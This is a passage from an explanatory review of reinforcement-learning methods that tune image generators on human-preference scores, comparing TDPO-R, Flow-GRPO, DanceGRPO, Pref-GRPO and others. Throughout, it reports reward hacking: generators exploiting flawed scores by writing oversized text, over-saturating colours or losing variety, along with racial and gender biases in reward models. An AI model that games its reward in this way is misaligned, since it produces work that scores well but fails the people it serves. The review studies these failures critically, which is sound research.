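The full version, TDPO-R, also counters over-optimisation by resetting some of the critic's neurons to random values every ten rounds. It resets the active neurons, which respond to the pictures, and leaves the dormant ones alone. Zhang and colleagues had expected dormant neurons to cause over-optimisation, as earlier research on reinforcement learning suggested, but resetting those made it worse, and so did resetting every neuron. They propose that active neurons remain too strongly influenced by early training, while dormant ones limit how closely the critic can fit a flawed score. The benefit of the resets is better established than this explanation.

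Zhang and colleagues trained generators on the LAION predictor, HPS v2 or PickScore and checked each with a score not used in its training. At the same training score, TDPO and TDPO-R had higher held-out scores than DDPO and AlignProp, including on eight animals absent from the training prompts. Resetting active neurons also worked better than a KL penalty. At aesthetic scores of about 7, TDPO-R still made both paintings and photographs, with backgrounds that suited the animals. The researchers didn't ask people to judge the pictures, so the evidence for TDPO-R is limited to held-out scores and a set of examples.

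The idea that different denoising steps need different rewards persists in *Explore or Converge?* (2026), which attributes reward hacking to using the same reward throughout denoising. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that generators trained on human-preference scores still fall back on recurring styles, colours and templates.

### Optimising the starting noise

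A developer can also leave the generator alone and adjust the random noise it starts from. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, did this with FLUX, a newer open generator, in a version that makes a picture in a single step. They followed the LAION predictor's gradient back to the noise and changed the noise 500 times for each picture, which took about ten minutes. The prompts were DDPO's animals, and ImageReward and HPS v2 served as held-out scores:

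| Penalty on the noise | Changes | LAION predictor | ImageReward | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 0 | 5.99 | 0.83 | 0.296 |
| None | 100 | 6.39 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| None | 500 | 8.11 | 0.35 | 0.264 |
| Length only | 500 | 8.15 | 0.77 | 0.288 |
| Hwang and colleagues' penalty | 500 | 8.44 | 0.84 | 0.293 |

Without a penalty, the ImageReward score fell by more than half in the first 100 changes, while the aesthetic score rose by only 0.4. ImageReward then fell only slightly as the aesthetic score climbed to 8.11. So pushing the aesthetic score to an extreme did not cause most of the drop in ImageReward.

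The likelier cause is the noise itself. FLUX learned to make pictures from noise in which every number is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Optimisation can turn this into patterned noise that the generator never received in training, and the results then look unrealistic. Hwang and colleagues therefore penalise noise that stops looking random:

penalty = |mean of x| + |√(mean of x²) − 1| + 25 × spectrum term

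where x stands for the numbers in the noise. The first two terms keep their average and spread close to the right values. Most earlier penalties, including the one on length in the table, check only properties of this kind, and some patterns pass. A checkerboard of +1s and −1s, for example, has a mean of exactly 0 and a mean square of exactly 1.

The spectrum term is meant to catch such patterns by splitting the noise into frequencies. Random noise has about the same average strength at all frequencies, while a regular pattern concentrates its strength in a few. An earlier penalty called PRNO is meant to catch them too, but it directly checks whether the numbers in the noise are correlated, which takes longer. In a test that started from checkerboard noise, the penalties that ignore such correlations left strong traces of the pattern even after 10,000 changes. PRNO did better but still left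 visible structure. The full penalty removed the pattern and gave a clean picture.

Keeping the noise similar to an ordinary random sample makes the method resemble best-of-N selection, because the untuned generator could have produced the same picture by chance. The search is far more efficient than random sampling, but it only finds pictures that the generator can already make.

The penalty prevented damage, but the held-out scores don't show that the pictures got better. The aesthetic score rose by almost 2.5 points, while ImageReward stayed about the same and HPS v2 fell slightly. When Hwang and colleagues optimised PickScore instead, on 60 more varied prompts, both held-out scores rose even without a penalty and rose further with one. PickScore, which also uses the prompt, has more in common with the held-out scores than the LAION predictor does.

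## Reinforcement learning on preference scores in newer image models

By 2025, most leading open image generators used flow matching, and the reinforcement learning methods designed for older diffusion models didn't work on them. That May, two papers solved this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu et al., 2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, FLUX and two video generators.

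### Comparing images made from one prompt

GRPO makes a group of images from one prompt, scores them, and turns each score into an "advantage":

advantage = (image's score − group's average) / group's standard deviation

Training then reinforces the steps that produced the better images, as in DDPO. But GRPO standardises each score using only the current group of images, so it suits large sets of prompts that seldom repeat. Xue and colleagues trained on more than 10,000 prompts, with 12 images for each, and report that earlier methods became unstable beyond about 100 prompts.

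Clipping keeps each update small. Once the probability of a step has changed by a set fraction (0.01% in DanceGRPO), changing it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective. Flow-GRPO also uses a KL penalty, but DanceGRPO omits it by default because Xue and colleagues saw little difference in performance without it.

GRPO needs to know how probable each denoising step was, but a flow model takes no random steps. Both methods therefore add fresh noise at every step during training:

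next picture = current picture + adjusted direction × Δt + σ√Δt × fresh noise

Here Δt is the size of the step and σ sets the amount of noise. The adjustment to the direction compensates for the added noise, so the generator still produces the same range of pictures overall. Each step now follows a bell curve, as in DDPO, which also makes the KL penalty simple. The tuned and original generators' bell curves have the same width and differ only in their centres, so for each step

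KL = (distance between the centres)² / (2σ²Δt)

Liu and colleagues found that too little noise slowed learning, while too much ruined the images, and they all scored zero. They also found that the generator could learn from rough images. Cutting the denoising steps from 40 to 10 during training made learning more than four times faster, and the finished generator still worked well with all 40 steps.

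### Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained a separate generator on each of three rewards. The first came from GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks the number, colour and position of objects. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the picture has three, the reward for counting is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The second reward measured how closely the lettering in the picture matched the requested text, and the third was PickScore. The untuned generator scored 63% on GenEval, 59% on text and 21.7 on PickScore. The last three columns of the table come from a separate set of prompts. DeQA measures technical image quality.

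| Reward | KL penalty | Result on its own task | LAION predictor | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text | No | 93% | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text | Yes | 92% | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.4 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.3 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

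An object detector doesn't measure how good a picture looks, and without the KL penalty the GenEval generator's pictures got much worse on all three quality scores. The penalty prevented nearly all of this damage without reducing accuracy, although training took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty does more than stop training early, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it does not for language models. The rewards may explain the difference, because a picture can show four giraffes and still look good, so a generator can score well on the detector's test and stay close to its original style. Gao and colleagues were optimising a flawed estimate of preference itself, so a higher score could accompany a worse output.

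When the model was trained on PickScore without the penalty, the quality scores stayed high, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. This could not have shown up in any of the scores in the table, because each is computed on one picture at a time. Xue and colleagues, who normally train without the penalty, also show a loss of variety after training.

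*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that, after 780 steps of a faster version of Flow-GRPO, added people that the prompts didn't mention and drifted towards an animated style. A KL penalty and tighter clipping only delayed such faults. *GARDO* (2025) says the penalty can also slow learning, because it keeps the generator close to the original model, which is usually worse than what training could reach.

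Liu and colleagues relied on automatic scores, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used human judges in *GDRO*. They trained FLUX to render text with Flow-GRPO and with their own method, then had people pick the best picture on three criteria. The percentages in the first column are each version's scores from the text-reading program.

| Version of FLUX | Best text | Best match with the prompt | Best quality |
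|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, stopped at 87% | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, trained to 95% | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| GDRO, stopped at 87% | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Tie between tuned versions | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

People could see the over-optimisation. The last eight points of score made almost no visible difference to the text, but the share of wins for quality fell by more than half. The heavily trained version had learned to write in huge letters, which the program reads easily, and the rest of the picture looked unnatural.

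GDRO reached the same text score as the milder Flow-GRPO version while keeping the original image quality. It learns from 16 images per prompt that the untuned generator made in advance. This probably helps because GDRO never rewards new ways to exploit the score that emerge during training.

### When tiny gaps in score drive training

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX with Flow-GRPO, using HPS v2 as the reward. Image quality collapsed at around step 160, and the colours became severely over-saturated while the score kept rising. When they instead used UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores images, the images became unnaturally dark.

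Wang and colleagues blame the formula for the advantage. Suppose four images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Subtracting the average, 0.3015, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.0011, gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give the same advantages, so training pushes as hard on four nearly equal images as on four very different ones. They call this an "illusory advantage".

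Tiny score gaps caused by chance would do limited harm, because their effects on the model would mostly cancel out over thousands of groups. A small but consistent bias is more dangerous because its effects add up. For example, if the more colourful of two equally good images always scores 0.001 higher, training repeatedly pushes the model towards more colourful images.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. A judge model compares every pair of images in a group, and an image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons, which raised the time spent computing rewards from three to seven seconds per training step. The main test was UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets specific requirements.

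| Reward | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | LAION predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX | 61.3 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS v2 | 58.8 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPS v2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, converted to win rates | 64.3 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO has the best results, but Wang and colleagues' explanation for them is doubtful. They argue that win rates help because win rates are more spread out than scores, but Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the extra spread. If the judge ranks the four images above in order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and normalizing turns these into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 again.

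Converting scores to win rates limits the influence of a single extreme image. In a group of eight, an image with an exceptional score can have an advantage of up to 2.65. After conversion, the top image's advantage is only 1.53 if the images fall into a clear order. This could matter when an image scores highly because of a flaw in the reward model. Judging by the published examples, the conversion reduced the drift towards dark pictures. On UniGenBench, though, it accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that separate Pref-GRPO from ordinary training on UnifiedReward. The rest came with the switch to a judge that compares images directly.

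People didn't judge the tuned generators' images. Five annotators checked Gemini's judgments on 400 items, and the judgments matched the annotators' majority 83% of the time. The held-out scores are weak evidence of image quality, because PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION predictor also rose for the HPS-trained generator, even though its images tended to be over-saturated. These scores might not reflect a similar fault in Pref-GRPO's images.

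### What four rewards did to one generator

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared different kinds of reward on Janus-Pro, an open generator that produces images as a sequence of tokens. They trained copies of it for about 3,000 steps on four rewards:

- HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
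- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and the detector together

The researchers tracked eight scores during training. Training on HPS raised HPS and the LAION predictor's score but lowered the detector's and ORM's. Training on the detector or ORM did the reverse. PickScore did not rise consistently under any reward, including HPS, although PickScore and HPS both come from people's choices between images. The HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The combined reward gave steadier, smaller gains.

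Each reward also changed how the images looked. HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, often so exaggerated that they looked unreal. The detector and ORM produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle, which were easy to recognise but less varied. Adding the detector to HPS didn't remove the excessive colour.

Under all four rewards, Hong and colleagues found distorted shapes, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. They suspected that the rewards couldn't detect such artifacts, so they built a test from 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made from the same prompt, and people had labelled one as free of artifacts and the other as flawed. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

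| Score | Preferred the clean image | Tie | Preferred the flawed image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA, another quality score | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

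HPS did no better than guessing, although the labellers for HPS v2 had instructions to look for distortion. The LAION predictor did worse than guessing, and chance alone would produce a result that lopsided only about 2% of the time. Its scores may reflect other differences between the paired images rather than the artifacts themselves. For example, a rich, crowded scene gives a generator more opportunities for mistakes than a plain one.

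Accuracy also doesn't distinguish ties from wrong answers. UnifiedReward, the detector and ORM often gave both images the same mark, but when they did prefer one, they chose the clean image 74% to 78% of the time, close to ArtifactReward's 80%. A tie gives training no direction, while HPS's wrong answers reward the flawed image.

### Did training make the pictures worse?

Hong and colleagues tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge. "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", for example, should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grades each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty. All four rewards raised all three scores for the smaller version of Janus-Pro, which has one billion parameters. Training it on HPS, for instance, raised its realism score from 0.355 to 0.452. These benchmark results are more favourable to the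 rewards than the researchers' conclusion that each reward improves its own measure and degrades the rest.

The larger version, with seven billion parameters, did less well. HPS lowered its realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and its consistency slightly, and the detector also lowered realism. ORM and the combined reward still raised all three scores. Results for HPS from the two GRPO projects that measured GenEval follow a similar pattern:

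| Generator | Measure | Untuned | Trained on HPS | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | GenEval | 42% | 52% | Xue and colleagues |
| FLUX | GenEval | 66% | 56% | Xue and colleagues |
| FLUX | GenEval | 63% | 59% | *Pref-GRPO* |
| Janus-Pro, 1 billion | WISE realism | 0.355 | 0.452 | Hong and colleagues |
| Janus-Pro, 7 billion | WISE realism | 0.547 | 0.475 | Hong and colleagues |

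The weaker generators improved and the stronger ones got worse. HPS v2 was trained on images from older generators, so a weak generator can probably improve a good deal by imitating the ones people preferred. A strong generator may already make better images than those, so it would mostly learn the score's quirks. Five results from studies with different settings can't establish this explanation, but they are evidence against the idea that training on a preference score generally makes pictures worse.

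The evidence also falls short of showing that training caused the artifacts, which would require showing that the untuned generator made fewer. Hong and colleagues instead report that the ArtifactReward score didn't rise meaningfully during training under any of the four rewards. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* includes results on EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a vision-language model grades how true to life a picture is. The smaller Janus-Pro scored 0.76 before training and between 0.76 and 0.78 after. This suggests that training with these rewards changed the artifacts little.

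All these benchmark grades come from models. People labelled the 202 pairs, but nobody compared the trained generators' pictures with the originals. GPT-4o may overlook an extra limb in a colourful picture, in which case the grades would overstate the gains in realism.

Xue and colleagues report that human artists consistently preferred tuned FLUX to the original on 240 prompts. They don't specify whether they trained that version on HPS alone or on HPS and CLIP together. This matters because HPS alone gave FLUX's pictures an "oily" look, while adding CLIP made them more natural and raised the GenEval score to 69%.

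### A reward for avoiding artifacts

ArtifactReward is a question put to an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, which has seven billion parameters. The model looks at a picture and answers whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no", compared with the probability of "yes":

score = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

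Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to improve the question they gave the model, without changing its weights. They began with a short question about whether anything looked unrealistic. In each round, a program collected the images that the model had misjudged, and a language model analysed the errors and rewrote the question. The program kept the versions that made the correct labels most probable for the next round. One of the resulting questions mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If these 200 images overlap with the 202 test pairs, the 80% accuracy is an overestimate.

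Adding ArtifactReward to the other rewards raised realism in every case:

| Reward | 1 billion | With ArtifactReward | 7 billion | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

The pictures also became less saturated, and GPT-4o gave those from the HPS-trained models lower scores for beauty. On the larger generator, the beauty score fell from 0.653 to 0.582. This drop barely changes WISE's overall score, because beauty makes up only 10% of it. Some users might prefer the prettier, less realistic picture, so we can't tell from the overall score which version people would choose.

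The judges also resemble the reward. ArtifactReward and all three benchmarks that Hong and colleagues used rely on models that can read pictures, and such models may share blind spots. A generator could learn to avoid the artifacts that these models notice and keep the ones that only people see. Still, the gains in realism are large and appear in every setting, and a separate artifact score is cheap to add. (The developers of Krea 2, a generator covered in the next section, also use one.)

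### Balancing several rewards

The simplest way to combine rewards is to add them, but a reward that varies widely then dominates the sum. Xue and colleagues calculate an advantage for each reward separately and add the advantages, which puts all the rewards on the same scale. Even so, a large gain on one reward can offset a loss on another.

Ba and colleagues try to prevent such trades with Pareto fronts. For each prompt, the untuned generator makes 50 images and several reward models score them. An image is on the front if no other image is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose image A scores 0.90 on ICT and 0.70 on HP, B scores 0.85 and 0.80, and C scores 0.84 and 0.75. A and B are on the front because each has the highest value on one score, but C is not because B scores higher on both. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards those on the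 front, pairing weaker images with front images so that the total squared distance between their scores is as small as possible.

Ba and colleagues argue that earlier methods fail because they set one target for all prompts, even though some prompts can't produce scores as high as others. But in the loss they criticise, that target is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient. The more important difference is probably that their method stops pushing an image once it reaches the front, while ordinary training keeps pushing.

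The method also removes bad rewards. GPT-4o checks the pictures at intervals for early signs of damage, and its judgments matched those of human experts in 90.5% of 200 test cases. When it finds damage, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. This removed CLIP and HPS, and training continued with ICT and HP, using fronts that the program updated along the way.

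Ten annotators compared the results on 300 prompts, judging visual appeal and how well each result matched the prompt. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry estimate of how often each alternative would beat the untuned generator.

| Alternative | Pareto method preferred | Estimated wins over the untuned generator |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 76% | – |
| Trained on HP alone | 61% | 67% |
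| Trained on HPS alone | 74% | 53% |
| Trained on a weighted sum of all four rewards | 80% | 45% |

This is the best human evidence for any of the multi-reward methods here, and it doesn't support simply adding more rewards. The weighted sum seems to have been no better than the untuned generator, while HP alone gave much of the benefit of the full method. Choosing a good reward may matter more than balancing several. But the estimates are rough. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/93, which suggests that each comparison used 93 verdicts or a small multiple of that. With 93 verdicts, a win rate of 61% is only just distinguishable from chance.

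### Rewards for a whole batch

Because rewards for single pictures can't discourage repetition, two projects from 2026 add a reward for the whole batch, based on the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A recognition network turns generated and real pictures into lists of numbers, and FID compares the average and spread of the two sets. A lower FID means the generated set as a whole looks more like the real one.

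*Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) reports that training on an ordinary per-image reward worsened a generator's FID from 8.3 to 34.3. Its images also lost variety and acquired strange rainbow patterns. Rewarding the generator for a lower FID might help, but calculating FID usually requires about 50,000 images, too many to generate at every training step.

*Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a cheaper version, which keeps running averages of the generated pictures' statistics. It also works out how much each picture contributes:

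reward for a picture = FID without it − FID with it

A picture gets a positive reward if leaving it out would make the set less like real pictures. When a generator keeps drawing grey wolves in snow, another adds little, but a brown wolf in a forest can bring the set closer to the range of real pictures. The method combines this reward with scores from HPS v2 and CLIP, which rate each picture separately.

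FID is also a proxy score. It measures similarity to real pictures, many of which people find dull, so a better FID doesn't mean that people like the results more. The usual human test wouldn't show this reliably either, because people compare only one picture from each generator and can't tell if one of them keeps making pictures that look the same. A fair test would show people several pictures from each generator for each prompt and ask which set they would rather choose from.

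## Average taste and the attempts to avoid it

A score can predict the average person's choices very well and still be wrong for a particular user. Tastes differ, and people sometimes want a picture most others would dislike, such as a murky photograph for a horror poster or an ugly drawing for a satirical magazine. Reward models have also learned preferences about who appears in a picture, which have little to do with its quality. Some developers have responded by training on a few people's taste instead of everyone's, and others by scoring pictures separately for each user.

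### Asking for a bad picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested what happens when a prompt asks for an unattractive picture. They took 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They also took 12 qualities, such as lighting, colour and detail, from VisionReward's labelling guide, along with the guide's description of a bad result on each. For every caption, they picked two to four qualities at random and had a language model rewrite the caption to ask for bad results on those. One rewritten prompt asks for a skier in heavy blur, with noise and a chaotic composition.

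Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. A vision-language model, which the researchers checked against 18 people, picked the picture that better fitted the rewritten prompt. The researchers then gave several scorers the rewritten prompt and both pictures, and counted how often the scorers gave the higher score to the picture the vision-language model had picked.

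| Scorer | Agreed with the judge | Whose choices it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | Nobody's |
| CLIP | 91.3% | Nobody's |
| PickScore | 85.1% | Users judging images from their own prompts |
| HPS | 83.5% | Users judging images from their own prompts |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | Hired annotators |
| MPS | 70.6% | Hired annotators |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% | Hired annotators |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | Annotators and Midjourney users |

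The prompts asked for deliberately flawed pictures, and the judge nearly always picked those, but HPSv3 preferred the conventional ones about 62% of the time. For one prompt that asked for a dark, noisy image, HPSv3 scored the conventional picture 11.6 and the one that followed the prompt 0.2.

The judge can't be right every time, and GPT-5 agreed with it in only 85% of cases. But CLIP and BLIP, which were not trained on human preferences, agreed with it almost always, so the prompts can't have been too hard to follow. Most of the other scorers are versions of CLIP or BLIP trained further on people's choices, and that training made them worse at this task.

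How much worse the scorers do seems to depend on who made the choices they were trained on. PickScore and HPS were trained on choices by people who had written the prompts themselves, and someone who types "blurry" presumably wants blur. Hired annotators judge pictures for other people's prompts, and those for HPS v2 were told to put beauty first. The scorers differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation.

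HPSv3 did worst here, though it was the most accurate public scorer on most of the earlier tests of average preference. Guo and colleagues criticise its filter, which keeps only near-unanimous verdicts and so discards most evidence of unusual tastes. They also point out that 89% of its annotators were between 18 and 40.

### Generators that tidy up the picture

Guo and colleagues tested ten generators from four families. The "success" column below gives the share of prompts for which the judge rated the picture from the rewritten prompt as a better fit to that prompt than the ordinary picture. The last two columns give average HPSv3 scores for both sets of pictures, measured against the original caption, as a rough guide to how conventionally attractive they are.

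| Generator | Success | HPSv3, ordinary picture | HPSv3, deliberately flawed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 56% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| FLUX tuned with DanceGRPO | 36% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| FLUX tuned with Pref-GRPO | 60% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 78% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SDXL | 72% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5, a preference-tuned relative of SDXL | 58% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 71% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
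| The same, tuned on GenEval | 72% | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 69% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 99% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

The DanceGRPO version of FLUX did by far the worst. Its pictures that were meant to be flawed scored almost as high as its ordinary ones, and for 64% of prompts they matched the request no better than the ordinary ones did.

The results are more mixed than Guo and colleagues' conclusion that tuning on general preferences conflicts with following such prompts. The DanceGRPO version and Playground did clearly worse than related untuned models. Tuning on PickScore made the flawed pictures look more conventional without significantly changing the success rate. The Pref-GRPO version did slightly better than the original FLUX. The damage seems to depend on which score a developer uses and how strongly they optimize for it.

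A generator might fail only because it can't start an ugly picture. To check this, the researchers gave two generators a finished ugly picture from Nano Banana and the prompt that produced it, and asked them to rework the picture. Both made it more conventional. The DanceGRPO version raised the picture's HPSv3 score by 3.1 points, and FLUX.1 Krea raised it by 2.2.

### Sad faces and famous paintings

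In another test, Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana to generate happy faces and then edit them to look angry, fearful or sad. They gave each scorer a prompt that described the negative emotion and checked whether it scored the matching face higher than the happy one.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPS v2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
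| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

The happy face was always the original and the others were edits, so a scorer that penalises traces of editing would appear to penalise negative emotions. Xu's study of skin tone found that kind of penalty in the LAION predictor. But the generators show a similar bias without any editing. For prompts requesting an angry face, BLIP's measure of how well the image matched the prompt averaged 0.51 for the original FLUX and 0.27 for the DanceGRPO version. The DanceGRPO version scored higher than the original on happy faces, so it hadn't lost the ability to draw expressions in general.

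The researchers also scored real art. HPSv3 gives Munch's *The Scream* 5.2, while Nano Banana's ordinary pictures average 12.1. That comparison is weak because HPSv3 was trained to compare pictures made for the same prompt, and these have different captions. In a larger test, about 10,000 artworks also scored significantly lower than generated images, and some scorers ranked them below the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. A generator trained on these scores loses reward whenever it imitates such styles, whatever the reason for the low marks.

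Prompts for political art had similar results. The conference poster by Guo, Qian and colleagues describes pairs of pictures on subjects such as war and pollution. In each pair, FLUX.1 Krea kept the grim subject and the DanceGRPO version produced a more polished picture. HPSv3 scored the polished picture higher in all 20 pairs. The researchers did not measure how critical each picture was because they thought any such number would be unreliable. They published the pictures for readers to judge instead.

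### Do most users want attractive pictures anyway?

Someone who types "a dog on a beach" probably wants an attractive picture, and Guo and colleagues accept that developers can make attractive pictures the default. They object only when the default overrides an explicit request. Nano Banana's results suggest that a model can have this default and still follow such requests. Its ordinary pictures score about as high as FLUX's, and it followed 99% of the unusual prompts.

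This test doesn't measure how many people ask for ugly pictures, so a developer could still argue that few do and that failing them does little harm. A language model wrote the prompts, and the flaws in them were combined at random, whereas a photographer who asks for blur usually wants it in an otherwise good picture. No artists judged whether the results would have been useful to them. The emotion test is more worrying, because a sad or angry face is an ordinary thing to ask for.

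Users can sometimes get around the bias with negative guidance, which steers a generator away from a list of unwanted qualities, such as "bright" or "sharp". Guo and colleagues found that this could produce the requested flaws, occasionally better than Nano Banana did, but it required carefully adjusting the list and the settings.

### Who appears in the picture

When a prompt says only "a doctor", a score can also influence who is shown as the doctor. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) by optimising the generator's starting noise while keeping its weights fixed, much as Hwang and colleagues did. They used three one-step generators and several reward models.

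They first searched for starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt mentioned only a doctor. Then they changed the noise to raise a reward model's score and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed, using CLIP to compare each picture with photographs of people who had stated their own race. As a control, they also optimised a simple measure of fine detail that was not trained on human preferences.

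| Score being raised | Asian, Black and Latino subjects who became White | White subjects who changed group |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89% | 1% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 3% |
| CLIP | 36% | 13% |
| PickScore | 21% | 22% |
| LAION predictor | 20% | 36% |
| Fine detail (control) | 20% | 10% |

The first column averages the rates for the three groups. The control's 20% rate shows that some subjects change whatever the score, either because the optimisation disturbs the picture or because the classifier makes mistakes. The rates for PickScore and the LAION predictor were no higher than the control's, so the shift towards White subjects isn't common to all reward models. The shift for HPS and ImageReward is far too large to be explained by the changes seen in the control.

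Scoring pictures directly gives the same kind of result. Abdel Magid and colleagues used the reward models to score sets of similar pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race and gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked the pictures of White people highest, even for prompts such as "dishonest", so their rankings didn't simply reflect an association between White people and good qualities. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether a picture matches its prompt, did show that association, ranking White people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones.

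Reward models also tended to score men higher in occupations that are mostly male in US employment statistics, and women higher in those that are mostly female. There were many exceptions in which they scored men higher in a mostly female occupation, but none in which they scored women higher in a mostly male one.

PickScore had a different problem. The researchers used prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone" and ran a classifier for sexual content on the pictures before and after optimisation. Raising PickScore increased the share of pictures the classifier flagged by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men.

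Pick-a-Pic's lightly supervised users are a likely source. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier investigation that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Letting users judge images made from their own prompts may have made PickScore better at following unusual prompts, but it also added whatever content those users wanted to see to the dataset.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that generators tuned on human preferences produce faces that are more attractive, less varied, younger, lighter-skinned and more often female. The shift towards female faces doesn't match the noise experiments, where raising the ImageReward score turned 39% of the women into men. Those prompts named occupations, which may explain the difference. The wording of the annotators' instructions also affected how strongly their choices favoured attractive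 faces, so a developer can reduce the bias while collecting the data. Subtracting the effect of attractiveness from the scores afterwards is only a partial fix, because it relies on another model's attractiveness ratings.

### Krea's case against averaging

In response to similar complaints, Krea, which makes AI image tools, made the more radical argument that developers shouldn't mix different people's tastes at all. The argument appeared in its 2025 announcement of FLUX.1 Krea, a version of FLUX developed with Black Forest Labs, the company behind the original. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's example of two users, one who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. A generator could learn to please either of them, but their combined preferences are "not biased enough to make either party happy".

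Some invented ratings out of 10 show how this can happen:

| Picture | First user | Second user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Minimalist drawing | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Pleasant compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A reward model that predicts average ratings ranks the compromise picture first, even though neither user likes it best. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pairwise comparisons instead gives all three pictures the same score, because the two users disagree about every pair. The scores then give training no signal about which style to favour.

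The argument depends on how much people like the compromise. If both users gave it a 4, it would have the lowest average. If most users loved fashion photography, that style would have a high average, and everyone would get it. Mixing tastes can therefore produce either a bland style or the majority's.

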